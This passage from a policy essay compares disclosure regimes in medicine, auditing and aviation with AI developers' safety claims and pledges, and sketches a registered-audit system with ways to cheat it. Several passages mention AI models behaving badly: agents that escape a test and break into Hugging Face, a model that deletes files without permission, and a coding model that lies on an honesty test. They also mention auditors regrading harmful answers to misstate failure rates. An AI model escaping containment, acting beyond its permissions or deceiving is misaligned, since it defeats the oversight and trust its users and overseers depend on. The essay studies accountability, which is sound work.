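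A few cases do not fit these categories. A criterion for biological risk might list the steps that beginners find hardest, which would show a would-be attacker where to seek help. The assessor could publish the general criterion and withhold the list.

The Financial Express column suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold when disclosure might enable harm. The company could correct factual errors, but the report would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any material disagreement. For the invented developer, the assessor might report regrading 3,000 answers, finding nine harmful, withholding the nine requests because they still work, and disagreeing with the developer about two of them. That would show customers that the 0.1% claim is probably false and give attackers almost no useful information.

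### Heart trials before and after registration

In American heart research, positive results became much rarer at about the time researchers began publicly declaring in advance what they were testing. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all 25 later trials, but none of the earlier 30, on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing their results.

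Registration could have this effect because a trial measures many things, and some will improve by chance. Researchers who have not named a main outcome can choose whichever result looks best afterwards. In 7 of the 30 earlier trials, the published paper did not specify a main outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48–56%) could have reported a success, close to the 57% for the earlier trials.

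Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care had also improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. The share of trials that used a placebo had changed little, from 60% of the earlier trials to 64% of the later ones.

What the trials measured also changed, but this does not explain the drop in the share that showed a benefit. Many of the earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which may be easier to improve than survival. The drop is just as steep, though, among the trials in the study's tables whose main outcome was a clinical event such as death, stroke or heart attack. By a rough count, 7 of 14 such trials showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards. The data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other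 changes around 2000, because every registered trial is also a later one.

The 8% may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials across medicine (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration in another field might therefore have a smaller effect.

The heart trials support publishing an AI test's plan and main measure in advance. They are not evidence for publishing the raw results, because registration did not require that. The effect of registration might also be weaker for AI tests, because a developer can send 3,000 requests to its own model in an afternoon and register the test only if the model passes, whereas nobody can secretly run a five-year heart trial before registering it.

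### Device faults the FDA kept out of view

For about two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some makers of medical devices report faults and injuries in periodic summaries that did not appear in its public database. Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, defended the programme in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. The agency had granted 108 exemptions since 1997 for well-known risks, which product labels often described, so that its staff could focus on new risks.

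The hidden reports nevertheless contained information that surgeons were looking for. After a surgical stapler locked during an operation, Dr Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database and found nothing about such failures. More than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* reported that in 2016 the FDA received 84 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions and nearly 10,000 hidden ones. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said he had never heard of the programme.

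The secrecy also made it harder to compare companies. Medtronic, the leading maker of staplers, had used exemptions, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it had not. Medtronic's public total therefore covered only part of its record, while Ethicon's should have covered all of it.

The FDA had all the reports of surgical stapler malfunctions but was slow to act on them. According to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, more than 56,000 of nearly 110,000 reports from 2011 to 2018 went to a database hidden from the public. In those years the FDA kept staplers in its lowest risk class, along with tongue depressors and bandages. RAPS's *FDA reclassifies surgical staplers, staples* recounts that the agency moved them to a higher class after its own review and press coverage drew attention to the risks.

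In June 2019 the FDA released the hidden data. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents, and ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* gives more than 6 million reports. KFF's figure is lower probably because it counted each report number only once. Reporters soon found 176 deaths in the data. The rules allowed companies to report certain heart-valve deaths there, but 59 of the deaths were ineligible, and only eight of those appeared to have been corrected. The FDA replied that ineligible deaths made up 0.001% of the reports and that it contacts manufacturers when it notices one.

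The release also showed how raw numbers can mislead. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million incidents, more than any other device, but the FDA pointed out that about 10% of Americans have diabetes and that most of them use a meter several times a day. If 30 million people took two readings a day for 20 years, 2.4 million faults would be about one in every 180,000 readings. Readers need that context, but the FDA could supply it in a sentence or two without hiding the reports.

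Publication may not have been enough to make staplers safer. The public database already listed more than 400 stapler deaths since 2011, and the device had stayed in the lowest class. Press attention may have mattered more than the hidden numbers. Nobody knows how many injuries earlier publication would have prevented.

AI regulators could repeat the FDA's mistake. A customer whose model deletes files without permission cannot find out that a thousand others have reported the same problem to the developer, and California's planned annual summary will not name developers. But a detailed report of an AI incident may describe an attack that others can repeat, whereas a report of a jammed stapler does not help anyone hurt a patient. The FDA's experience is therefore a better argument for publishing product names and incident counts than for publishing transcripts.

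### Audit criticisms with a 12-month deadline

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed American companies, uses the threat of publication to get problems fixed. By law, its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls stay private if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report. The firm can therefore avoid embarrassment by fixing the problems, which it could not do if the criticisms were published immediately.

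PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) explains that a firm does not always have to fully fix a problem, since suitable steps and "reasonable progress" can be enough. The staff consider whether the firm has made a change that addresses the criticism and is well designed, in operation and effective. Strong efforts can count in a firm's favour even if a later inspection finds the same kind of deficiency. The firm has the full 12 months to submit its evidence, and the board decides only afterwards, so a criticism that is still private after a year may be undecided. Even if the board has accepted the firm's response, the problem may remain.

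The board's published results are also hard to interpret, because much of the process behind them is secret. Each cycle, it reports the share of inspected audits that lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. For the four largest firms, this share was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the board, analyzes these figures in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He puts the odds that chance alone produced the latest fall at 1 in 14,000.

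The firms may have improved, or the regulator may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. The four reports' dates spanned nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the commission to remove findings, but he calls this speculation. If there is an innocent explanation, confidentiality rules may prevent either body from giving it.

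An outsider noticed the sudden fall only because the board must publish deficiency rates, and confidentiality then prevented him from finding the cause. If an AI assessor published only its verdicts, readers could see that it had started passing more models, but not whether the models had become safer. Kramer suggests that clients' audit committees ask their auditors which findings disappeared between the draft and final reports, since the auditors are free to tell them. AI developers' large customers could ask them the same question about outside assessments, if the assessment contracts allow the developers to answer.

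The 12-month period would be too long for AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and published the system card for its successor, Astra, eight weeks later. A criticism of GPT-5.6 could stay private until most customers had moved to another model. A shorter period that also ended when the developer released a new model would suit AI better. It is also uncertain whether the threat of publication makes audit firms fix problems faster. The falling deficiency rates do not show whether it does, because they come from the part of the report that is always public.

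### Confidential reports from pilots

The best-known argument for confidential reporting comes from aviation. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, United warned its own pilots but had no way to tell other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. *Secret is safe*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reports that United had also confidentially told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said it did not know what to do with the information.

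The FAA set up a safety reporting programme in 1975 and, according to AOPA, received no reports in the first six months. The pilots' union objected to sending reports to the agency that could punish its members, so NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over in April 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports since then.

NASA's independence was probably not the only reason for the increase. The FAA also offered reporters stronger protection from penalties, so the effect of confidentiality is hard to separate from the effect of immunity. Some pilots may also have waited for NASA's programme, because the FAA signed its agreement with NASA in August 1975, less than four months after launching its own programme. But immunity cannot explain the whole increase, since about 42% of reports do not concern a broken rule.

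The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the limits of this protection. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot reported it within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved, and the FAA states that NASA has never breached their confidentiality.

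NASA's reporting system hides people's names but publishes many of the hazards they report. NASA places selected reports in a public database, with "ZZZ" in place of the airport's name, and has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that can fix the problems. Reports to the system influenced the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981. However, NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented, and cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong.

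The method would work less well for reports that AI companies make about themselves. Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot because there are so many pilots, but only a few companies build frontier models. A report that an unnamed developer's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face would have left readers with very few companies to suspect.

Confidential reporting suits individual employees better. A grader at the hypothetical developer could report the nine changed answers to an outside body, which could investigate and publish the problem without naming the grader. Aviation rules would give no immunity to the manager who ordered the regrading, because the act was deliberate. The body would have to be independent of the developer, since NASA warns that companies running their own reporting systems may suppress information that makes them look bad. It would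 also help if the body had no power to punish anyone. SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations to California's Attorney General, but that office can sue their employer, so someone who only wants a hazard fixed may hesitate to report to it.

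## Whether reputation makes developers disclose

A developer with good safety results has a reason to publish them even if no law requires it, because customers may suspect that a silent developer has something to hide. If customers were suspicious enough, developers would protect their reputations by disclosing nearly everything customers need to know. In AI, this pressure seems to make most large developers publish something, but it has not made them keep their strictest pledges.

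### Five developers deciding whether to publish

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. In their models, buyers treat silence as bad news, so every seller except the worst does better by disclosing.

Suppose five developers have safety records of quality 1 to 5, with 5 the best. Customers know this range but not which developer is which, so they value every silent developer at the average of the silent group. If nobody publishes, that average is 3. Developers 4 and 5 are better than that, so they publish. The average of the other three is 2, so developer 3 publishes too. Developers 1 and 2 now average 1.5, so developer 2 also publishes. Only developer 1 stays silent, and customers correctly value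 it at 1.

Now suppose that publishing costs each developer 1.2 on the same scale:

| Still silent | Value of staying silent | Value of publishing for the best of them | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 | Publishes |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 | Publishes |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 | Stays silent |

Developers 1, 2 and 3 all stay silent, and customers cannot tell the average one from the worst.

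The outcome also depends on what customers expect. If they already expected developer 3 to publish, they would value it at 1.5 if it stayed silent, so it would do better to publish and have 1.8 left after the cost. Developers can therefore have reason to keep disclosing once customers expect it, even if they would not have started otherwise.

### Which of the conditions hold for AI

Milgrom's result requires that customers can verify what a seller discloses, that they notice when it withholds something, and that disclosure costs nothing. None of these conditions fully holds for AI.

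Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law could make a seller's statements reliable. Chaudhury audited published AI safety claims and found that only about a fifth were directly verifiable. When customers cannot verify a claim, developer 1 can publish the same words as developer 5, so developer 5 gains little from telling the truth.

Customers also need to know that the developer has a result to withhold. Suppose each of the five developers has an even chance of having run the test, and customers cannot tell which ones did. Some silent developers are then untested, and untested developers average 3. Customers therefore rate a silent developer at about 2.6, so a developer whose result is 1 or 2 does better by staying silent, even if publishing is free. A developer can also avoid bad news by never running the test.

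Buyers may also have too little attention to take in all the facts. For this case, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Someone who reads a launch post instead of a 200-page system card should make the same assumption about the figures the post omits.

Publishing a number costs a large developer little money, but it may help rivals or attackers, or give a plaintiff evidence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes earlier research in which a firm may also withhold a good result because publishing it would make later silence about a bad one harder to explain. A developer that reports a failure rate of 0.1% for version 4.2 can expect questions if it reports nothing for version 5.

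The argument also assumes everyone agrees on what counts as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns firms that are unsure what their audience wants. AI developers often face this problem, since a model's skill at finding software flaws may impress investors but alarm regulators.

### A laboratory test of silence

People can fail to treat silence as bad news even when all of Milgrom's conditions hold. Jin and colleagues had 324 participants play a game in pairs at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer showed one player, the sender, a number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or stay silent, at no cost. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. Receivers knew that silence meant the sender had chosen not to report.

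Senders with a 4 or a 5 reported it more than 90% of the time, and those with a 3 did so more than 80% of the time. Senders with a 2 reported it only 44.5% of the time, although the theory predicts that they always would. When receivers got no feedback after each round, their average guess of a silent sender's number was between 2.2 and 2.3, so a sender with a 2 did better by saying nothing.

Other receivers learned the true number after every round. Their average guess fell to 1.9, and senders moved towards disclosing everything but the lowest number. AI customers rarely get such feedback. A company that buys a model from a silent developer may never learn the failure rate, so it has little chance to become more sceptical.

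### Why a vague claim can be safer than a precise one

In Milgrom's model a seller gains nothing by being vague, because buyers assume the worst that its words allow. If a seller says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, buyers infer it does not exceed the standard by much. Buyers this sceptical would take a developer's claim of "robust safeguards" to mean the weakest safeguards that anyone could call robust.

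The incentive reverses if customers give some credit for vague claims and punish only claims that someone refutes. Suppose a precise claim is worth 3 to a developer, a vague one is worth 2, and a refutation loses the developer 10. The precise claim is the better choice only if the chance of refutation is below 10%. When 100 people separately test a 0.1% claim that is only just true, the chance that at least one of them refutes it by luck is about 30%. The precise claim is then worth nothing on average, even though it is true, while a vague claim such as "robust safeguards" is still worth 2.

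Pledges have the same problem. A developer might make ten precise pledges and keep eight, while a rival makes one pledge too vague for anyone to show it was broken. If the public counts only broken pledges, the first developer looks worse, although it has done more.

### Pledge trackers and silent edits

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them on a site called Watchtower. Gallagher describes several of its cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

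The clearest case involves xAI, which made the most precise pledge. In August 2025, the company published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. Anyone could compare that score with the limit, though xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

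In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

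Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". It released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google at first pointed to the older model's evaluations, then later said it had done additional ones. Because Google put no number on "material", outsiders could argue that the promise applied but could not prove it.

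The Midas Project chose and judged these cases itself, so they are not a reliable measure of how often companies break pledges. But they show that a violation is easier to demonstrate when the pledge includes a number, which gives developers a reason to avoid numbers.

A developer can also edit a pledge before anyone catches the company breaking it. Zhu's study found that readers often cannot learn what changed from developers' own accounts of their revisions. Readers who do not notice that a pledge is gone cannot hold its removal against the company.

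Developers could make the changes easy to see. Anthropic lists the dated versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 it provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked. The list has no redline for version 3.0, the largest revision so far.

Otherwise, the public depends on a few volunteers and small organisations to compare versions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, two well-known trackers by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch and AISafetyClaims.org, had not been updated since September 2025.

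### Scores for transparency and safety

Indices compare developers on a fixed list of subjects, so they can show where a developer has disclosed nothing, which a tracker of broken pledges would miss. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average was 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but lack an incentive to lead.

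The average in the 2024 edition was 58, although that edition covered a different set of companies. Asking developers for information seems to increase disclosure. Developers that took part in 2024 disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. For the 2025 index, seven companies submitted their own reports and the index team had to write the other six, including Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

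Customers may also influence disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points as the other nine for openness about how they build their models. Business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract, which makes missing information harder to overlook. But with only four such companies, the difference may have other causes. Stanford HAI attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to industry-wide incentives.

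The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, grades safety practices as well as disclosure. For its July 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

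| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | D- | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Grossman and Milgrom would predict this pattern, with the better developers speaking and the worse ones staying silent. But answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, and the answers gave the experts more to credit, so silence may have lowered the grades as well as reflected poor practice. xAI, which had answered previous surveys, did not answer this one and fell from fourth place to seventh.

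The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company is doing little about safety or just disclosing little. One of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy more than safety practice. The grades are therefore better evidence of what companies are willing to show than of how safe their models are.

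### Anthropic's changed pause pledge

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer quotes the policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

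In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Firstpost reported a statement in which Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition".

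The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to find bad news, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold might have forced the company to pause while its rivals kept going. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, as describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. In terms of the five-developer example, the pledge acted as a very high disclosure cost that fell only on developers with bad results.

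The new policy relies more openly on reputation. Anthropic sets itself nonbinding public safety goals and grades its own progress. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective ones if the cost is comparable. But it no longer promises to protect model weights against state attackers on its own, and instead recommends this protection for the whole industry.

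#### What the critics say

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, at first viewed the change rather negatively. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pause pledge would have attracted far more attention than publishing a worrying risk report. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without becoming more transparent. They came to see the new version more favourably, because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make a pledge it would not keep.

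They also point out that a footnote in the old pledge let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, so it received credit for a stricter promise than it had made.

Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely consider the change a broken promise, and that some now regard AI companies' safety pledges as worthless. If that view spreads, a developer that intends to keep its pledges will find it harder to benefit from making them.

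Gallagher criticizes what Anthropic did when pledges gained legal force. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed pledges stayed in the voluntary policy, where breaking them carried no legal penalty. Anthropic may have had other reasons for using two documents, but a company that expected to be penalized for precise pledges would act this way.

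#### The effect on its reputation

The AI Safety Index's reviewers criticised the change, but Anthropic's grade stayed at C+. Other companies have also retreated. In December 2025, METR counted eight published frameworks with conditions for halting development. By July 2026, four of the eight companies behind them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

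Concern for its reputation did not stop Anthropic from removing the pledge, though it may have influenced the company's decision to announce the removal publicly and list its reasons. Anthropic's higher risk rating in August fits the idea that bad news is easier to publish when it does not trigger a pause, but it does not show that the old policy would have kept the rating down.

### Making silence and vagueness cost more

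An index could list the subjects that matter and give no points for silence or for a claim that nobody could refute. In the earlier example, this would cut the value of a vague claim from 2 to 0, so a precise claim would be worth more than a vague one if its chance of refutation were below 30%, up from 10%.

The scoring has to let a developer break some precise pledges and still outscore a vague rival. If each kept pledge earns one point, the developer that kept eight of ten stays ahead as long as the deduction for each broken pledge is less than four points. The index must also set a minimum standard for each subject, or developers will collect points for precise claims that are trivially easy to meet. The existing indices do some of this. The Transparency Index gives credit only for what a company discloses, and the AI Safety Index gives companies that have not published a safety framework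 low or failing grades in that category.

Customers may need help to draw the right conclusion when a developer leaves something undisclosed. VoxEU recommends that policymakers help them understand "the sound of silence". A buyer's guide could print "not disclosed" beside rivals' failure rates, and add what later tests found about products whose makers had not disclosed theirs. That would give customers some of the feedback that made receivers in the laboratory more sceptical.

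Developers would be more likely to report their own mistakes if prompt self-corrections were treated more leniently. Suppose a developer finds an error in a published claim and would lose 10 points of reputation if outsiders refuted it. If outsiders have a 20% chance of finding the error, hiding it loses the developer 2 points on average, so it will come forward only if a correction would lose it less than that. But if corrections did no damage to reputation, a developer could publish a flattering figure at launch, win customers with it and correct it a month later. The leniency should therefore shrink with time and end once an outsider has reported the error. It should also shrink if a developer's errors repeatedly favour its own product.

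Penalties for false statements, such as those in SB 53, make precise claims more believable, but only if they are large enough to deter lying. Gallagher notes that SB 53's maximum penalty is tiny compared with OpenAI's valuation, then $730 billion. Larger penalties would deter more lies, but they would also make honest developers more cautious about giving numbers.

The threat of a lawsuit can also change how people interpret silence. *No news is good news* models a manager who can be sued for concealing bad news, and finds that this risk can make the market less suspicious of the manager's silence. That trust is reasonable if concealment is dangerous for the company. If the law punishes false statements but permits silence, customers have no such reason to trust a silent developer, and a cautious developer's lawyers will advise it to say less.

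## A combined design and the ways to cheat it

A developer could enter the 0.1% claim in a public log, and an auditor could test it against confidential evidence before customers rely on it. No government or company runs such a combined system. The steps below illustrate how one might work. They draw on existing proposals, but the dates and deadlines are invented.

### Registering the claim and the test

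On 1 February the developer logs the full claim that from 1 March to 31 May, version 4.2 with classifier version 7 gives working intrusion code in response to at most 0.1% of single English requests. The entry includes the test plan. An auditor will send 3,000 requests once, grade the answers by the published rule, and pass the claim only if no answer contains working code. The developer adds hashes of the model and the classifier, and the auditor adds a commitment to the request file, which the developer has not seen.

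The plan also has to cover what happens after a single failure. Suppose the auditor finds one harmful answer and extends the test to 4,700 requests, which would be enough to support the claim with one failure if the test's length had been fixed in advance. A model with a true rate of exactly 0.1% could then pass with either no failures in the original test or one in the extended test, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.7%. The plan can correct for this by starting with more requests, but only if the auditor decides on the extension before seeing any results.

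The grading rule also needs to be set in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which examines how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. Even exact numbers can leave it unclear what was counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but did not report how many of them were harmful, so the share could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

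*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a procedure for registering AI evaluations. Evaluators define their goals, choose their methods, write a plan and submit it to a time-stamped repository before they collect data. They can change the plan later, but they explain each change in a final report. Registration can be private or public, but in the combined regime everything except the requests is public from the start.

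Prototype software for this step, called PRML, already exists. According to its developer's description on the funding site Manifund, it puts nine fields, including the metric and the pass threshold, into a file, hashes the file and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. Anyone can later check that the threshold existed before the run. PRML does not prove that the result is correct, and it does not yet have a standard way to link the file to evidence from the run itself. The developer says almost nobody has adopted this kind of check. One assurance firm objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That may be enough for its clients, but other readers would have to take the firm's word for when it wrote the plan.

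### The audit and the record of the decision

In February the auditor runs the test inside an enclave, which attests to the hashes of the model and the classifier. The auditor grades the answers itself, so no manager at the developer can regrade them. It also sees evidence the public does not, including the developer's earlier tests and samples of real traffic. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If the developer withheld its earlier tests without such justification, the auditor could count that against the claim and say so in the log.

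The developer records its decision to release the model on the day it makes that decision. The record lists who decided, what evidence they had and any objections. The developer then logs a hash of the record. If harmful answers from an earlier test came to light in June, investigators could use the record to check whether the managers had known about them. A memo written in June would be much weaker evidence, because its writers would already know what had gone wrong. *Reproducibility* (2025) makes a similar argument for registering research: people who have seen the data tend to form explanations that fit it, and then become overconfident in them.

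Accountants work on the same principle. Andrews (2026), writing from within the accounting profession in *The 1970 Law That Solves AI’s Legitimacy Crisis*, complains that much AI use at work leaves no audit trail and nobody legally responsible. An audit trail lets someone trace a disputed figure to its source. It is most reliable when staff record each event as it happens, before they have a reason to make the entry look better.

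Such records are also useful in company law. *The Documentation Paradox* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that a record made at the time has become "the condition of legal protection", and gives the example of directors who use minutes to defend their oversight. It also notes that an AI notetaker can produce a recording, a transcript, a summary and several drafts from a single meeting. If these disagree, the developer could later pick the most convenient one. The developer should therefore log the hash of one signed record and keep the others for the auditor.

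### The verdict, the redactions and the dissent

On 26 February the auditor logs that it found no harmful answers in 3,000 requests, which supports the claim at 95% confidence. It publishes a redacted report and logs a hash of the full one, so an oversight body can later confirm that nobody rewrote the redacted passages.

Each redaction has its own entry. One might record that the developer removed four lines about how the classifier ranks requests, calling them a trade secret, and that the auditor agrees and considers them irrelevant to the verdict. Another might record that the developer removed a paragraph about an earlier test, citing security, and that the auditor disagrees and thinks the paragraph bears on the claim. A customer who reads the second entry can ask about the earlier test before signing a contract.

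The log also records dissent, so that readers can tell a unanimous verdict from a narrow one. For example, a member of the audit team might think the requests were too simple, or the developer might dispute a criticism of its monitoring.

### Expiry, retesting and the sealed file

If the developer replaces the classifier on 10 April, the claim lapses that day. Its status changes to "expired" on a public register, a website that shows the current status of every claim and links to its log entries. The auditor cannot shorten the retest much, because supporting a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 clean answers however small the change was. But the requests are cheap to send, and the auditor can save money by having its staff review only what has changed.

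Brundage and colleagues suggest checking fast-changing things more often. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they occur, and monitor the product's behaviour automatically. In the hypothetical regime, a serious incident in April would trigger a review even if the developer had changed nothing.

If the system stays the same, the auditor publishes its request file on 1 May, a month before the claim expires. Readers check the file against the commitment and can send the same requests to the product. Publishing the file early does little harm to the test, because the developer cannot train the model or the classifier on the requests without changing a listed component, which would end the claim. The auditor writes new requests for the next test, and may have to withhold old requests that could work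 on other companies' models.

### A refutation and a ruling

Suppose that on 12 May a security researcher registers a test of 1,000 new requests, and on 20 May reports six failures. Five failures are enough to count against the claim, so the register marks it "disputed". The developer has five business days to respond, and argues that two of the six requests had a disguised purpose, which the writing rule does not allow.

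Someone has to rule on each refutation. The log operator lacks the expertise, and the auditor would be judging its own work. Brundage and colleagues propose fair arbitration when auditors and developers disagree, for example by the body that oversees auditors. That body could also appoint panels to rule on refutations, excluding anyone who worked on the audit.

The panel agrees with the developer about the two requests. Four failures remain, one short of the limit, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would produce four or more only about 2% of the time. So the panel orders a test of 10,000 fresh requests and announces beforehand that 18 or more failures will refute the claim. A model with a rate of 0.1% would reach 18 about 1.4% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.3% would do so about 99% of the time. The panel logs the result, its reasons and any dissent. A ruling in June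 would still matter, because the developer will probably want to make the same claim about its next version.

Disputes need deadlines so that a developer can't let one run until the claim expires. Andrews recommends the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 as a model for governing AI. The act gave people the right to see their credit files and challenge errors, and required credit agencies to trace disputed items to their sources and correct mistakes within set times. Its deadlines are a better model for AI than its reliance on agencies to investigate themselves, because a developer has far more to lose from one refuted safety claim than an agency has from one corrected file.

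### Seven ways to cheat

| Way to cheat | Defence | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | The operator refuses entries that lack a threshold, a test or an end date | A precise claim about an easy or unimportant test |
| Unlogged tests | The auditor registers the plan, then runs hidden requests once | An earlier failed audit that the auditor agreed to keep quiet |
| A swapped model | Attestations link customers' answers to the logged hashes | Components that nobody hashed, and customers who do not check |
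| A captured auditor | An oversight body assigns auditors and repeats a random sample of audits | Mistakes common to the whole profession |
| Abusive redaction | The log gives the reason for each removal and the auditor's opinion of it | Evidence that the auditor never received |
| Outdated claims | Claims expire on a set date or when a listed component changes | New methods of attack on an unchanged system |
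| False refutations | Testers register first, submit transcripts and lose a deposit if they invent results | Genuine failures that arose by luck, and weak challenges that delay good ones |

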